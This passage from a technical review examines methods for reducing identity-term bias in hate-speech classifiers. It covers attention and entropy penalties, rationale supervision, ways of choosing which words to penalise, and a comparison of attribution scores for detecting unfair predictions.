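- *The alternative weights did not come from a model.* Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone. They did not show that any trained model would produce those weights.
- *A prediction can have more than one explanation.* The film reviews average 179 tokens, and the network condenses them into one number. Many weightings will give the same number, but the model still settled on one of them.

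Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights were informative, they used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights were evidently higher on useful words. On hospital notes about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones, with an F1 of 0.932 against 0.931.

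The dispute has continued since. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides rely mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. But they defend "efficient attention", which keeps only the components of the weights that affect the output, so their argument gives little support to penalties on raw weights. Raw weights can change without affecting the output, for example when attention moves between two positions that hold the same value vector.

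Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is much weaker when applied to a penalty. Unlike ordinary training, an attention penalty rewards a model for weights that hide which words it uses, because it adjusts the whole network to lower the attention on certain words while keeping the predictions accurate. This is a search for the kind of model that Wiegreffe and Pinter showed can exist. So even if attention is informative in an ordinary model, it may not be in a penalised one.

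### Spreading attention without a word list

Attanasio and colleagues wanted a penalty that needs no list of sensitive tokens. Their entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR) rewards every token for spreading its attention widely. The measure of spread is entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

With four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if a token gives each of them a weight of 0.25, and 0.59 if it gives one of them 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. Training proceeds as follows:

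1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
2. Pass the averages through another softmax, so that they again add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy for every token, including the marker, and average it over the text.
4. Add up the averages for all twelve layers of BERT, multiply by the strength α and subtract the result from the task loss.

The extra softmax greatly reduces the differences in entropy between texts. In the example above, it raises the lower entropy from 0.59 to 1.31, while the higher one stays at 1.39. The strength of this penalty is therefore not comparable with that of a penalty on ordinary entropy.

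EAR acts on the attention each token gives rather than the attention it receives. Attanasio and colleagues reason that a token that attends mostly to itself, as "girl" does in their illustration, has taken in little context, and that the classifier is more likely to treat it as evidence on its own. Spreading the token's attention should make the classifier use the rest of the sentence.

But spreading attention evenly does not stop a model from relying on single words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network, which gave every word equal attention weight, could not use context, yet it reached an F1 of 0.863 on film reviews by adding up evidence from individual words. A toxicity classifier with even attention could likewise learn to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

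Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on English and Italian tweets about women and on English tweets about many groups. The table gives their results in per cent. The template AUC measures how well the classifier separates hateful from harmless template sentences that mention the same identity word, averaged over the identity words.

| Tweets | Training | Template AUC | F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
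| Women, English | Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Women, English | EAR | 80.1 | 70.8 |
| Women, Italian | Ordinary BERT | 47.3 | 83.6 |
| Women, Italian | EAR | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Many groups | Ordinary BERT | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Many groups | EAR | 74.3 | 91.9 |

The English tweets about women provide the best evidence, with a gain of nine points on the templates and no loss on real tweets. The Italian result is weak evidence about bias, because both classifiers separate the templates slightly worse than chance.

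The jump in F1 on the tweets about many groups is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of those tweets are hateful and a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 93.6. On the templates, half of which are hateful, flagging everything would give 66.7, and EAR scored 67.5. The classifier apparently flags most texts, including harmless ones. The gain in AUC from 69.4 to 74.3 may still be real, because AUC does not depend on the threshold, but an operator would have to choose a new threshold to benefit from it.

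Entropy can also show which words a finished classifier has overfitted to. Attanasio and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuned models on their training data and listed the words with the lowest average entropy. Most were slurs or insults, but the lists also included "girls", "trying" and "okay". They warn that such a list may be incomplete and may contain harmless words.

EAR did worse in later tests. Wang and colleagues applied it to four classifiers, two based on BERT and two on RoBERTa, and measured individual unfairness for race, gender and religion. On Civil Comments, EAR reduced individual unfairness in two of the twelve cases (17%), and one of those reductions is too small to show in the rounded figures. On Jigsaw, their other dataset of comments, it reduced unfairness in 50% of cases, including religion for all four classifiers. But it roughly doubled the individual unfairness for race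 in one classifier, from 1.30 to 2.57 percentage points.

Its effect on group disparity was also mixed. For BERT on Civil Comments, the disparity in false negatives fell from 11.98 to 7.11 points for gender and from 30.90 to 26.52 for religion, but rose from 10.04 to 11.71 for race.

The two studies used different metrics, which may explain their conflicting results. Template AUC improves if the classifier separates "I hate all women" from "I love all women", and wider attention could plausibly help with that. Individual unfairness falls only if the output changes less when "black" replaces "white", but nothing in EAR's loss compares groups or treats their names differently from other words.

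### Steering attention towards annotators' reasons

A third design trains the model to attend to particular words. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had three annotators label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label (rationales). They highlighted an average of between five and six words per post, and posts averaged 23 tokens.

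Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into a target by giving each token a 1 if an annotator had highlighted it and a 0 otherwise, averaging these values over annotators, and applying a softmax. A plain softmax makes the target too flat. In a 23-token post where every annotator highlighted the same five tokens, each of the five would get 0.09 and every other token 0.03. Dividing the averages by a temperature such as 0.2 before the softmax changes these figures to 0.20 and 0.001. For normal posts, the target is the same for every token.

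The loss then compares the target tᵢ with the attention aᵢ that the marker gives each token in BERT's final layer:

loss = task loss − λ Σᵢ tᵢ log aᵢ

They set λ to 100, which gave the best classification performance.

The effect on a sensitive token depends on the post. In a normal 20-token post containing "gay", the target for the word is 0.05, so training penalises high attention from the marker to that word. In a hateful post, the target may be high if annotators highlighted the group's name, as they often did. For example, "white" is one of the three most common content words in the highlights for offensive posts. This method can therefore increase the attention on identity words, unlike an attribution penalty on those words.

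Mathew and colleagues measured bias with three kinds of AUC, treating hateful and offensive posts together as toxic.

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and normal posts that mention the same group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not, so false alarms about the group lower it.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not, so missed abuse of the group lowers it.

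The combined score was an average of ten groups' scores that gave more weight to the worst ones. For example, two groups scoring 0.9 and 0.7 would have a combined score of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a plain average.

| Model | Match with highlights (F1) | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.369 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Recurrent network, supervised attention | 0.506 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
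| BERT | 0.497 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, supervised attention | 0.411 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

All three bias scores improved for BERT, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8%. But for the recurrent network, BPSN AUC, the measure most closely related to the false alarms that identity words cause, fell from 0.662 to 0.636. Mathew and colleagues nevertheless say that supervision improved every bias measure.

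It is also unclear why BERT improved. The supervision was meant to make its attention match the highlights, but the match became worse, so the fairness gain must have another cause. Perhaps it came from the even target for normal posts, which would discourage BERT from focusing on identity words where they are harmless. Mathew and colleagues did not test the two kinds of target separately.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, achieved a much closer match. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), supervises only one of BERT's heads, head 7 in layer 8:

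loss = task loss + α × (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here L is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the head's attention from the marker to token i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales highlighted the token. The term cannot reach zero when several words are highlighted, because each has a target of 1 but the attention must add up to 1. With five such words, the term is smallest when each gets 0.2. The term applies only to hateful and offensive posts, so nothing penalises attention to identity words in normal posts.

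In one of their examples, a harmless post used a reclaimed slur. The supervised head put 99% of its attention on that word, but the model still labelled the post correctly. The amount of attention on an identity word doesn't determine whether the model raises a false alarm.

On the HateXplain data, the match with the highlights rose to 0.651, compared with 0.411 for BERT under the earlier method. SRA's subgroup AUC was 0.714, its BPSN AUC 0.718 and its BNSP AUC 0.835. The subgroup AUC is well below the 0.762 that Mathew and colleagues reported for ordinary BERT, but Eilertsen and colleagues' own model scored about the same without the supervision, so the gap isn't evidence that the supervision did harm.

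Their test of different supervision strengths is more informative. As α rose from 0 to 100, the correlation between attention and the highlights went from −0.08 to 0.65, but the subgroup AUC barely changed, staying between 0.711 and 0.722. On a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments, the subgroup AUC was 0.717 without supervision and 0.716 at α = 100. The supervision may not explain much of the high BNSP AUC either, since they describe the improvement over their own baseline on the Portuguese data as slight.

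One explanation is that the model can satisfy the supervision with one head and base its prediction on the rest, since BERT has eleven other heads in the same layer and four more layers above it.

Problems with the labels also limit what these results can show. Eilertsen and colleagues found that SRA's predictions disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels to be problematic. Some posts labelled "normal", for example, contained derogatory language about a group. Removing the 335 posts raised SRA's F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But the reviewers looked only at posts where SRA disagreed with the label, so removing some of them was bound to raise its score.

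### Whether explanations fit all groups equally well

Human rationales can also be used to check whether a model's explanations are equally good for posts about different groups, which matters if moderators use explanations to decide borderline cases. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured how closely attribution scores match the human highlights in HateXplain. They averaged the match over posts about each of eight groups and took the difference between the best and worst averages.

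Their method, Fair-REF, supervises the model with rationales but does not supervise its attention. It adds two components to RoBERTa. One predicts whether annotators highlighted each token. The other, an adversary, predicts the group from the model's internal representation of the post, and training changes the representation to make this harder. The table shows what each component contributes, using integrated gradients for the attribution scores. The match between these scores and the annotators' highlights is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every highlighted word scores higher than every other word.

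| Training | Match with highlights | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 0.55 | 0.058 | 74.8% |
| Rationales only | 0.58 | 0.052 | 75.6% |
| Adversary only | 0.56 | 0.036 | 75.9% |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 76.3% |

Rationale supervision improved the explanations overall but did little to close the gap between groups. Most of the reduction in that gap came from the adversary, which does not use the highlights.

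The figures need some caution. Talukdar and colleagues give ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy as 69.2% in their main comparison, almost six points lower than in this table. They also report a gap of 0.08 for BERT, but their averages for its best and worst groups, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11. A smaller gap means only that the explanations resemble human ones to a more similar degree across groups. The table does not include error rates by group, so it cannot show whether the decisions became fairer.

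## Which words to penalise, and when relying on them is right

Most of the penalties described so far need a list of words and apply to any reliance on those words. That is right for many texts, but hate speech is by definition aimed at groups, so a classifier sometimes needs to use the fact that a text names one.

### Hard cases

A classifier is right to rely on a word if the correct label depends on that word. One way to check is to replace the word, first with another group's name and then with a word that doesn't name a group. Replacing "gay" in "I am gay" with "straight" or "tired" would not change the correct label, so any effect of "gay" on the toxicity score is a mistake.

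In an attack, by contrast, the identity word can affect whether the text is toxic. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "These people are immigrants. They are terrible." This is toxic, but the same complaint about computers is not. Naming a different group would leave the label unchanged, so the classifier needs to detect that the target is a group of people, but not which group. The paper also mentions "You are so smart for a woman", which is an insult only because it names a group.

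How much a classifier needs to rely on a group's name depends on the label. An insult can be toxic whoever it is aimed at, but it is hate speech only if it attacks a group. Wang and colleagues define hate speech this way, but their datasets label toxicity in general. Their results may therefore understate how much accuracy a classifier trained to detect only hate speech would lose under a penalty.

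A target of zero is still correct when "black" means a colour, because the word should not raise the toxicity score of "I bought a new black desk". Methods that substitute another group's name work less well here, because "Asian desk" makes no sense.

Relying on slurs is easier to justify. Wang and colleagues exclude texts with slurs because a slur can be direct evidence of toxicity, and a penalty would teach the model to discount it. But people also use reclaimed slurs harmlessly, so context still matters.

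The hardest case is a stereotype that is hateful only about one group, as in the earlier example of telling Mexicans to go back to their country. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal predictions in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group. They add that the size and direction of the difference vary with the task and the culture, which makes a general rule hard to write.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues looked for such sentences in about two million Gab posts that each named one group. In 2.9% of the posts, a language model gave the original name a higher probability than any other on a list of 77. The researchers then hid the name in 500 of these posts and tried to pick it from four options. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rest of the sentence often reveals the group, so a classifier might recognise many of these stereotypes without relying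 much on the name. A stereotype is also weak evidence by itself, because stereotypical content is not always hateful, as *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) points out.

### Whether the target should be zero

The practical argument for a target of zero is that nobody knows what other number to choose. A number estimated from the training data would reflect the skew that the penalty is meant to correct.

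There is also an argument from principle. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adopt fairness through unawareness, the standard that an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race or religion. They compare text classification to lending, where an automatic system should not rely on an applicant's race. The analogy is imperfect, because race has no bearing on whether someone should get a loan, whereas the group a post mentions can be part of what makes the post hateful. Greco and colleagues allow for this by exempting words that the task requires.

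Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object that group names are key information for detecting hate speech, though not for tasks such as sentiment analysis. When they masked the names, BERT's F1 fell from 73.3 to 71.2 on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on Stormfront. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar loss in a linear classifier, which adds up a separate weight for each word. Removing 25 group names lowered its F1 on Gab from 59.6 to 53.4, though its accuracy on harmless news articles rose from 75.6% to 89.7%.

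These losses don't prove that the reliance was legitimate, because the test posts have the same skew as the training posts. A linear classifier cannot learn that a name matters only next to a demeaning phrase, so much of its loss probably came from removing the general association between the name and hate, which a penalty is supposed to remove. BERT can learn such combinations, so its loss is harder to interpret.

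Kennedy and colleagues say that models should match group names with the right context rather than ignore them. They can still set the target for those names to zero because the target applies to the SOC score, which averages over contexts and so leaves the model free to use combinations of words. A zero target is harder to reconcile with that aim under plain occlusion and gradient penalties, which score the name in the actual text.

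A target of zero also doesn't help a group if the classifier overlooks abuse aimed at it. Nejadgholi and colleagues studied a classifier already trained to reduce identity bias. They wrote short sentences pairing a subject with an adjective, such as "Muslims are" followed by a positive or negative word. Then they shifted the model's internal representation of 1,000 random tweets slightly towards the average representation of these sentences, and counted how often the toxicity score rose. With "they" as the subject, very negative adjectives raised the score for 87% of tweets, and neutral adjectives raised it for none.

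With "gay people", "Black people" or "Muslims" as the subject, the score often rose even when the adjectives were positive. With "disabled people", the score did not change even when the adjectives were very negative. A penalty could help with the first problem but not the second. The test counts how often the score rises, not by how much, so it doesn't show how many decisions would change.

### Lists made by hand and from linear models

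The simplest way to make a list is to write down group names or borrow them from earlier work. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues started with the terms Dixon and colleagues used and added related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Wang and colleagues also drew on earlier studies of bias, and their list has 222 words for each gender.

Kennedy and colleagues instead started from the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier, as a way to find words that a classifier is likely to misuse. A list made this way depends heavily on the dataset. Only ten of their 25 words also had large weights on the Stormfront dataset, so the shorter list they used there lacks "gay" and "women".

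The 25 words include "mexican" but not "mexicans", and "africans" but not "african". These odd gaps can matter because BERT may represent the singular and plural as separate tokens, as it does with "muslim" and "muslims".

The list also includes "gay" and "women" but not "straight" or "men", presumably because the last two seldom appear in abuse. But individual unfairness depends on the occlusion scores of both words in a pair. Even if the penalty reduced the score of "gay" to zero, a large score for "straight" could still make the classifier score two sentences differently when they differ only in those words.

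### Detecting the words during training

Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, argue that a fixed list will miss some words the model misuses and include others it doesn't. Their method builds the list while BERT is training:

1. Train for 1,000 steps without a penalty. Every 50 steps, calculate each word's false positive proportion, which is the share of all posts containing the word that the model wrongly flags.
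2. Shortlist the words whose proportion exceeds 0.65 in at least seven of the last ten checks.
3. Compute SOC scores for the shortlist, which is about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and keep the words that score above 0.45.
4. Train for 1,000 steps with a penalty on these words.
5. Train for 1,000 more steps without it.

The loss in step 4 is

loss = task loss + λ Σ |ŷ − y| φ(w)²

Here y is the correct label, ŷ is the predicted one and φ(w) is the word's SOC score. The factor |ŷ − y| is zero when the prediction is correct, so the penalty applies only to misclassified posts. The model can therefore rely on a group's name without penalty when it correctly flags a post as hateful.

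Step 1 avoids computing SOC scores for tens of thousands of words, but it can miss important ones. Cai and colleagues claim to prove that any word with a high average score on false positives must also have a high false positive proportion, but this is incorrect. A word that appears in 1,000 posts and causes one false positive could score 0.9 in that post, yet its false positive proportion would be only 0.001.

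The more serious problem is that hateful posts containing a word lower its false positive proportion. Suppose a word appears in 100 posts, 60 of them hateful, and the model flags all 100. The word's false positive proportion is 0.4, too low for the shortlist, even though the model wrongly flagged all 40 harmless posts. The method can therefore miss words for the groups most often abused in a dataset. It missed "homosexual" and "transgender", and Cai and colleagues explain that relying on these words often led the model to the right answer.

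The final list had 32 words, 12 of which were also on Kennedy and colleagues' list. Some of the new words, such as "immigrant" and "african", are sensible additions. Others, such as "traitor", "corrupt" and "terrorist", do not name a social group and may be legitimate evidence of abuse. Cai and colleagues accept this and call their method a misuse detector, not a bias detector. They point out that a model can also be too sensitive to a word like "nazi", which appears in ordinary discussions of history.

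They compared the method with a SOC penalty on the fixed list of 25 words, using the same penalty strength. The table gives averages over ten runs on Gab, in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.0 | 48.6 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
| Fixed list | 86.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 55.8 |
| Detected list, after step 4 | 88.9 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 51.7 |
| Detected list, after step 5 | 89.1 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 52.5 |

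The accuracy column is not very informative, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90.4%. The detected list's final F1 is 3.1 points above the fixed list's, or about five standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the better choice of words may not be the reason, because the fixed-list penalty applied to every post throughout training, whereas the detected-list penalty applied only to misclassified posts and only for a third of training. Cai and colleagues did not test the fixed list on the shorter schedule. Their method also missed more hateful posts than a classifier trained without a penalty, with recall 6.6 points lower.

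The evidence on fairness is weaker. The average false positive proportion ended near zero for the detected words and at about 0.1 for the fixed list, but the two averages cover different words. During step 5, the detected words' SOC attribution scores rose slightly while their false positive proportion kept falling.

The penalty also affected words that were not on the list, with the SOC scores of "homosexual" and "transgender" falling by more than half. In another test with only six penalised words, the scores of "islamic" and "jewish" closely followed those of penalised words with similar embeddings. The score of "race", whose embedding is less similar, followed them less closely. This effect makes gaps in a list less harmful, but penalising "terrorist" could also weaken the classifier's reliance on other words it needs. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping lists short.

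### Using a language model to pick the words

NLPGuard, a system by Greco and colleagues, changes the training data instead of adding a penalty, but its first two steps could produce a list of words to penalise.

The first step, the explainer, runs integrated gradients on texts that the classifier labels toxic. It averages each word's score over all its occurrences and ranks the words by that average. Greco and colleagues applied it to a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and kept the top 400 words.

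The second step, the identifier, uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to classify whether each word refers to one of the nine characteristics protected by the UK's Equality Act 2010, such as race, disability and religion. GPT-3.5-Turbo selected 93 of the 400 words, while a dictionary of 51 identity terms from earlier work matched nine. Two experts selected 72 and 66, so the model probably included some words it shouldn't have. Its agreement with the two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.67 and 0.56. Crowdworkers' agreement with them was lower, at 0.48 and 0.44, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is old.

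A better language model would still be asked whether a word refers to a protected characteristic, not whether a classifier may rely on it. Words strongly associated with toxicity are likely to include slurs, many of which refer to such a characteristic. The identifier also judges words without context. When Greco and colleagues gave it up to ten example sentences for each word, its labels overlapped with the original ones by only 75%.

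The third step, the moderator, edits the training data so that the operator can train a new classifier. Greco and colleagues repeated the first two steps on the new classifiers, and the table shows the results. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Change to the training data | Protected words in top 400 | Of these, new | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | – | 0.815 |
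| Delete sentences with a protected word | 37 | 21 | 0.816 |
| Delete the word | 40 | 19 | 0.828 |
| Replace it with a similar word | 56 | 20 | 0.812 |
| Add copies with five similar words | 80 | 30 | 0.783 |
| Replace it with a broader term | 51 | 19 | 0.812 |

Deleting the words more than halved the number in the top 400 without reducing F1. But 21 of the deleted words remained there, presumably because BERT had learned associations with them in pretraining, and another 19 protected words were new to the top 400. Turnover was higher in a sentiment classifier, where deleting the 16 protected words among the top 200 negative words left two of them there, but 14 others took their place. A list made from one model can therefore be out of date for the next, so an operator would have to repeat the search after retraining.

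The count is also a limited measure of reliance. The ranking always has 400 places, so a protected word can stay in it even if its effect on the output has become much smaller. The count does not measure whether the new classifier treats groups more equally.

### How complete a list needs to be

Wang and colleagues tested how much an incomplete list matters. They penalised only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured fairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. The short list reduced bias slightly less than the full one and preserved accuracy slightly better. They conclude that explanation methods remain useful when nobody can list every relevant word.

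The difference may be small for several reasons. Pronouns are very common, so penalising five of them may affect a large share of the texts about men or women. The effect may also spread to words with similar embeddings, as it did in Cai and colleagues' experiments. For individual unfairness, the lists had little room to differ because BERT's average for gender was already low before any penalty.

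The first reason applies much less to other groups. English has no pronouns that mark religion, race or sexual orientation, so references to these groups are probably spread over more and rarer words. If five words made up 80% of the references to one group and 25% of those to another, a five-word list for each would leave far more of the second group's texts without a direct penalty. Wang and colleagues ran this test only for gender. They also excluded texts that named more than one of the groups they were comparing, which a real moderation system could not do.

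Other results suggest that leaving words off the list can matter. The SOC penalty that Attanasio and colleagues tested did much worse on tweets about women when they left out "woman" and "women". Those words are probably among the most common identity words in such tweets. Wang and colleagues' short list, by contrast, kept the most common ones. Garg and colleagues' substitution penalty also did little for identity words held out of training. Which words a list omits may matter more than how many, and even a complete list of group names would not cover words that only suggest a group, such as "headscarf".

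## Which methods suit the purpose

The choice of attribution method depends on what a developer wants to do with the scores. In the broadest comparison, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wang and colleagues used attribution scores to detect biased predictions, to choose the fairest of several models, and to train fairer models with a penalty. The scores worked well for detecting biased predictions but not for choosing a model. Training with a penalty improved some fairness measures but not others.

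### The models and scores compared

The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets and mentioned race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Both appear to draw on the same archive of news-site comments, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B without further training. They also made six versions each of BERT and RoBERTa using standard bias mitigation methods, including balanced training data, counterfactual data augmentation and the entropy penalty EAR. To reduce bias in the prompted models, they added labelled examples to the prompt, asked the model to imagine a world without bias, or told it not to rely on stereotypes.

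They tested 16 kinds of attribution score:

- raw attention, attention rollout and attention flow
- gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift, each as a signed mean and as an L2 norm
- occlusion, both signed and as an absolute value
- KernelSHAP, DecompX and progressive inference, which uses a language model's intermediate predictions

DecompX ran only on BERT and RoBERTa, and progressive inference only on the language models, so each model had 15 scores.

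### Detecting biased predictions

A score is useful for detection if it is high on the comments where the model is most unfair. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed the sensitive-token attribution and individual unfairness of each comment. They then correlated the two within each combination of group and predicted label, such as comments about black people that the model classified as toxic. The fairness correlation is the average absolute value of these correlations.

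Because the fairness correlation uses absolute values, it would be above zero even for random scores. The race test on Civil Comments had 4,000 comments in four combinations. If each combination had 1,000 comments, random scores would average about 0.025, and somewhat more if the sizes were unequal, so values of 0.02 to 0.06 are close to useless.

The table gives the results for race, along with each score's comprehensiveness, which measures how faithfully the score reflects the model's use of all the words in a text.

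| Score | BERT: fairness correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: fairness correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 4.37 | 0.02 | 9.04 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 4.01 | 0.04 | 10.57 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
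| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 4.72 | 0.31 | 12.44 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 10.78 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
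| Progressive inference | – | – | 0.03 | 10.32 |

Occlusion and attention did best on BERT, but attention was much weaker on Qwen3-4B, where the L2 norms of the gradient methods did best. Rollout and flow were no better than chance on Qwen3-4B. One reason may be the bias towards early words in such models, which Abnar and Zuidema warned about.

The gradient's L2 norm separates fair from unfair predictions better than one would expect from its correlation of 0.32. When Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions into halves by this score, the mean individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. The upper half therefore contained about 98% of the total unfairness.

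Part of this success may come from the model's confidence rather than its use of identity words. When a model is almost certain of a label, swapping one word seldom changes the probability much, so individual unfairness is low. If Wang and colleagues differentiated the probability, as their notation suggests, the factor p(1 − p) described earlier would also make the gradient small on these comments. Both the gradient and individual unfairness would then be higher on uncertain predictions, whichever words the model relied on. The paper doesn't compare the scores with a measure of uncertainty, which would have tested this.

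With two groups, a developer can measure individual unfairness directly by running the model once more, on the counterfactual text. Attribution only estimates it, but needs just a list of sensitive tokens, not a sensible replacement for each one, so it still gives a score for "I bought a new black desk". However, the experiments checked the scores against swaps, so they provide little evidence about texts where a swap makes no sense.

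Occlusion and the L2 norms also did well when Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B classified 1,000 tweets about men or women by sentiment. Fairness correlations were lower for models with little unfairness to detect, such as those trained with counterfactual data augmentation.

### Why signed means do badly

Individual unfairness has no sign, so it is just as high when "black" makes a comment's toxicity score too low as when it makes the score too high. Suppose the sensitive token's signed scores in three comments are 2, 0 and −2, and the individual unfairness is 2, 0 and 2. The correlation between the two is zero, although the absolute value of the signed score predicts the unfairness perfectly. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation: signed scores have to get the direction of each word's contribution right, while L2 norms and attention do not.

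The sign cannot be the whole explanation, because signed occlusion did almost as well as absolute occlusion on BERT. A sensitive token may usually push the prediction in the same direction within one group and one predicted label, in which case keeping the sign does little harm.

Averaging over the embedding may do more damage. The mean of a plain gradient has no clear interpretation, and its fairness correlation on BERT is only 0.06. The means of input × gradient and integrated gradients estimate a word's contribution, and their correlations are 0.30 and 0.45. This explanation fits less well on Qwen3-4B, where the correlation for the mean of integrated gradients is only 0.04.

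### Faithful scores are not always useful ones

Researchers often choose an attribution method by its faithfulness, or how accurately its scores reflect what the model uses. Wang and colleagues measured this in two ways, masking between 5% and 50% of the tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are masked. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are left. A faithful method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

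DecompX was the most faithful method for BERT on both measures, but its fairness correlation was only 0.40, while raw attention was much less faithful and reached 0.62. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a poor guide to which method will detect bias. Across methods, the rank correlation between the table's two columns is about −0.04 for BERT, which supports their conclusion. For Qwen3-4B it is about 0.56, so faithfulness may be relevant there.

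One reason for the mismatch is that faithfulness depends on how a method ranks all the tokens in a text, while detection depends only on the sensitive ones. The two versions of occlusion show this, as they differ only in whether scores keep their sign. Taking absolute values cuts comprehensiveness on BERT from 13.16 to 0.79, because words that count against the predicted label rank alongside words that support it, and masking both kinds has little net effect. The change hardly matters for the sensitive tokens, and the fairness correlation rises slightly.

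The other reason is that faithfulness tests mask words, while individual unfairness depends on swapping them.

### Language models and people as judges

A developer could also ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B's predictions about race, using Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked it to list the five words that had most influenced the answer, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included a sensitive token.

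| Judge | Predictions flagged | Mean unfairness, flagged | Mean unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient L2, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers were misleading, since the predictions it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed most of the unfairness. The judges had a harder task, though, because they were given only text, while the gradient comes from inside the model that made the prediction. Both judges are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment doesn't settle how well a current model would do.

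In a small study of whether attribution scores help human auditors, six annotators first judged the toxicity of 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. They then saw scores from three attribution methods and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias and how easy each explanation was to interpret.

| Score shown | Correlation of bias ratings with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
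|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

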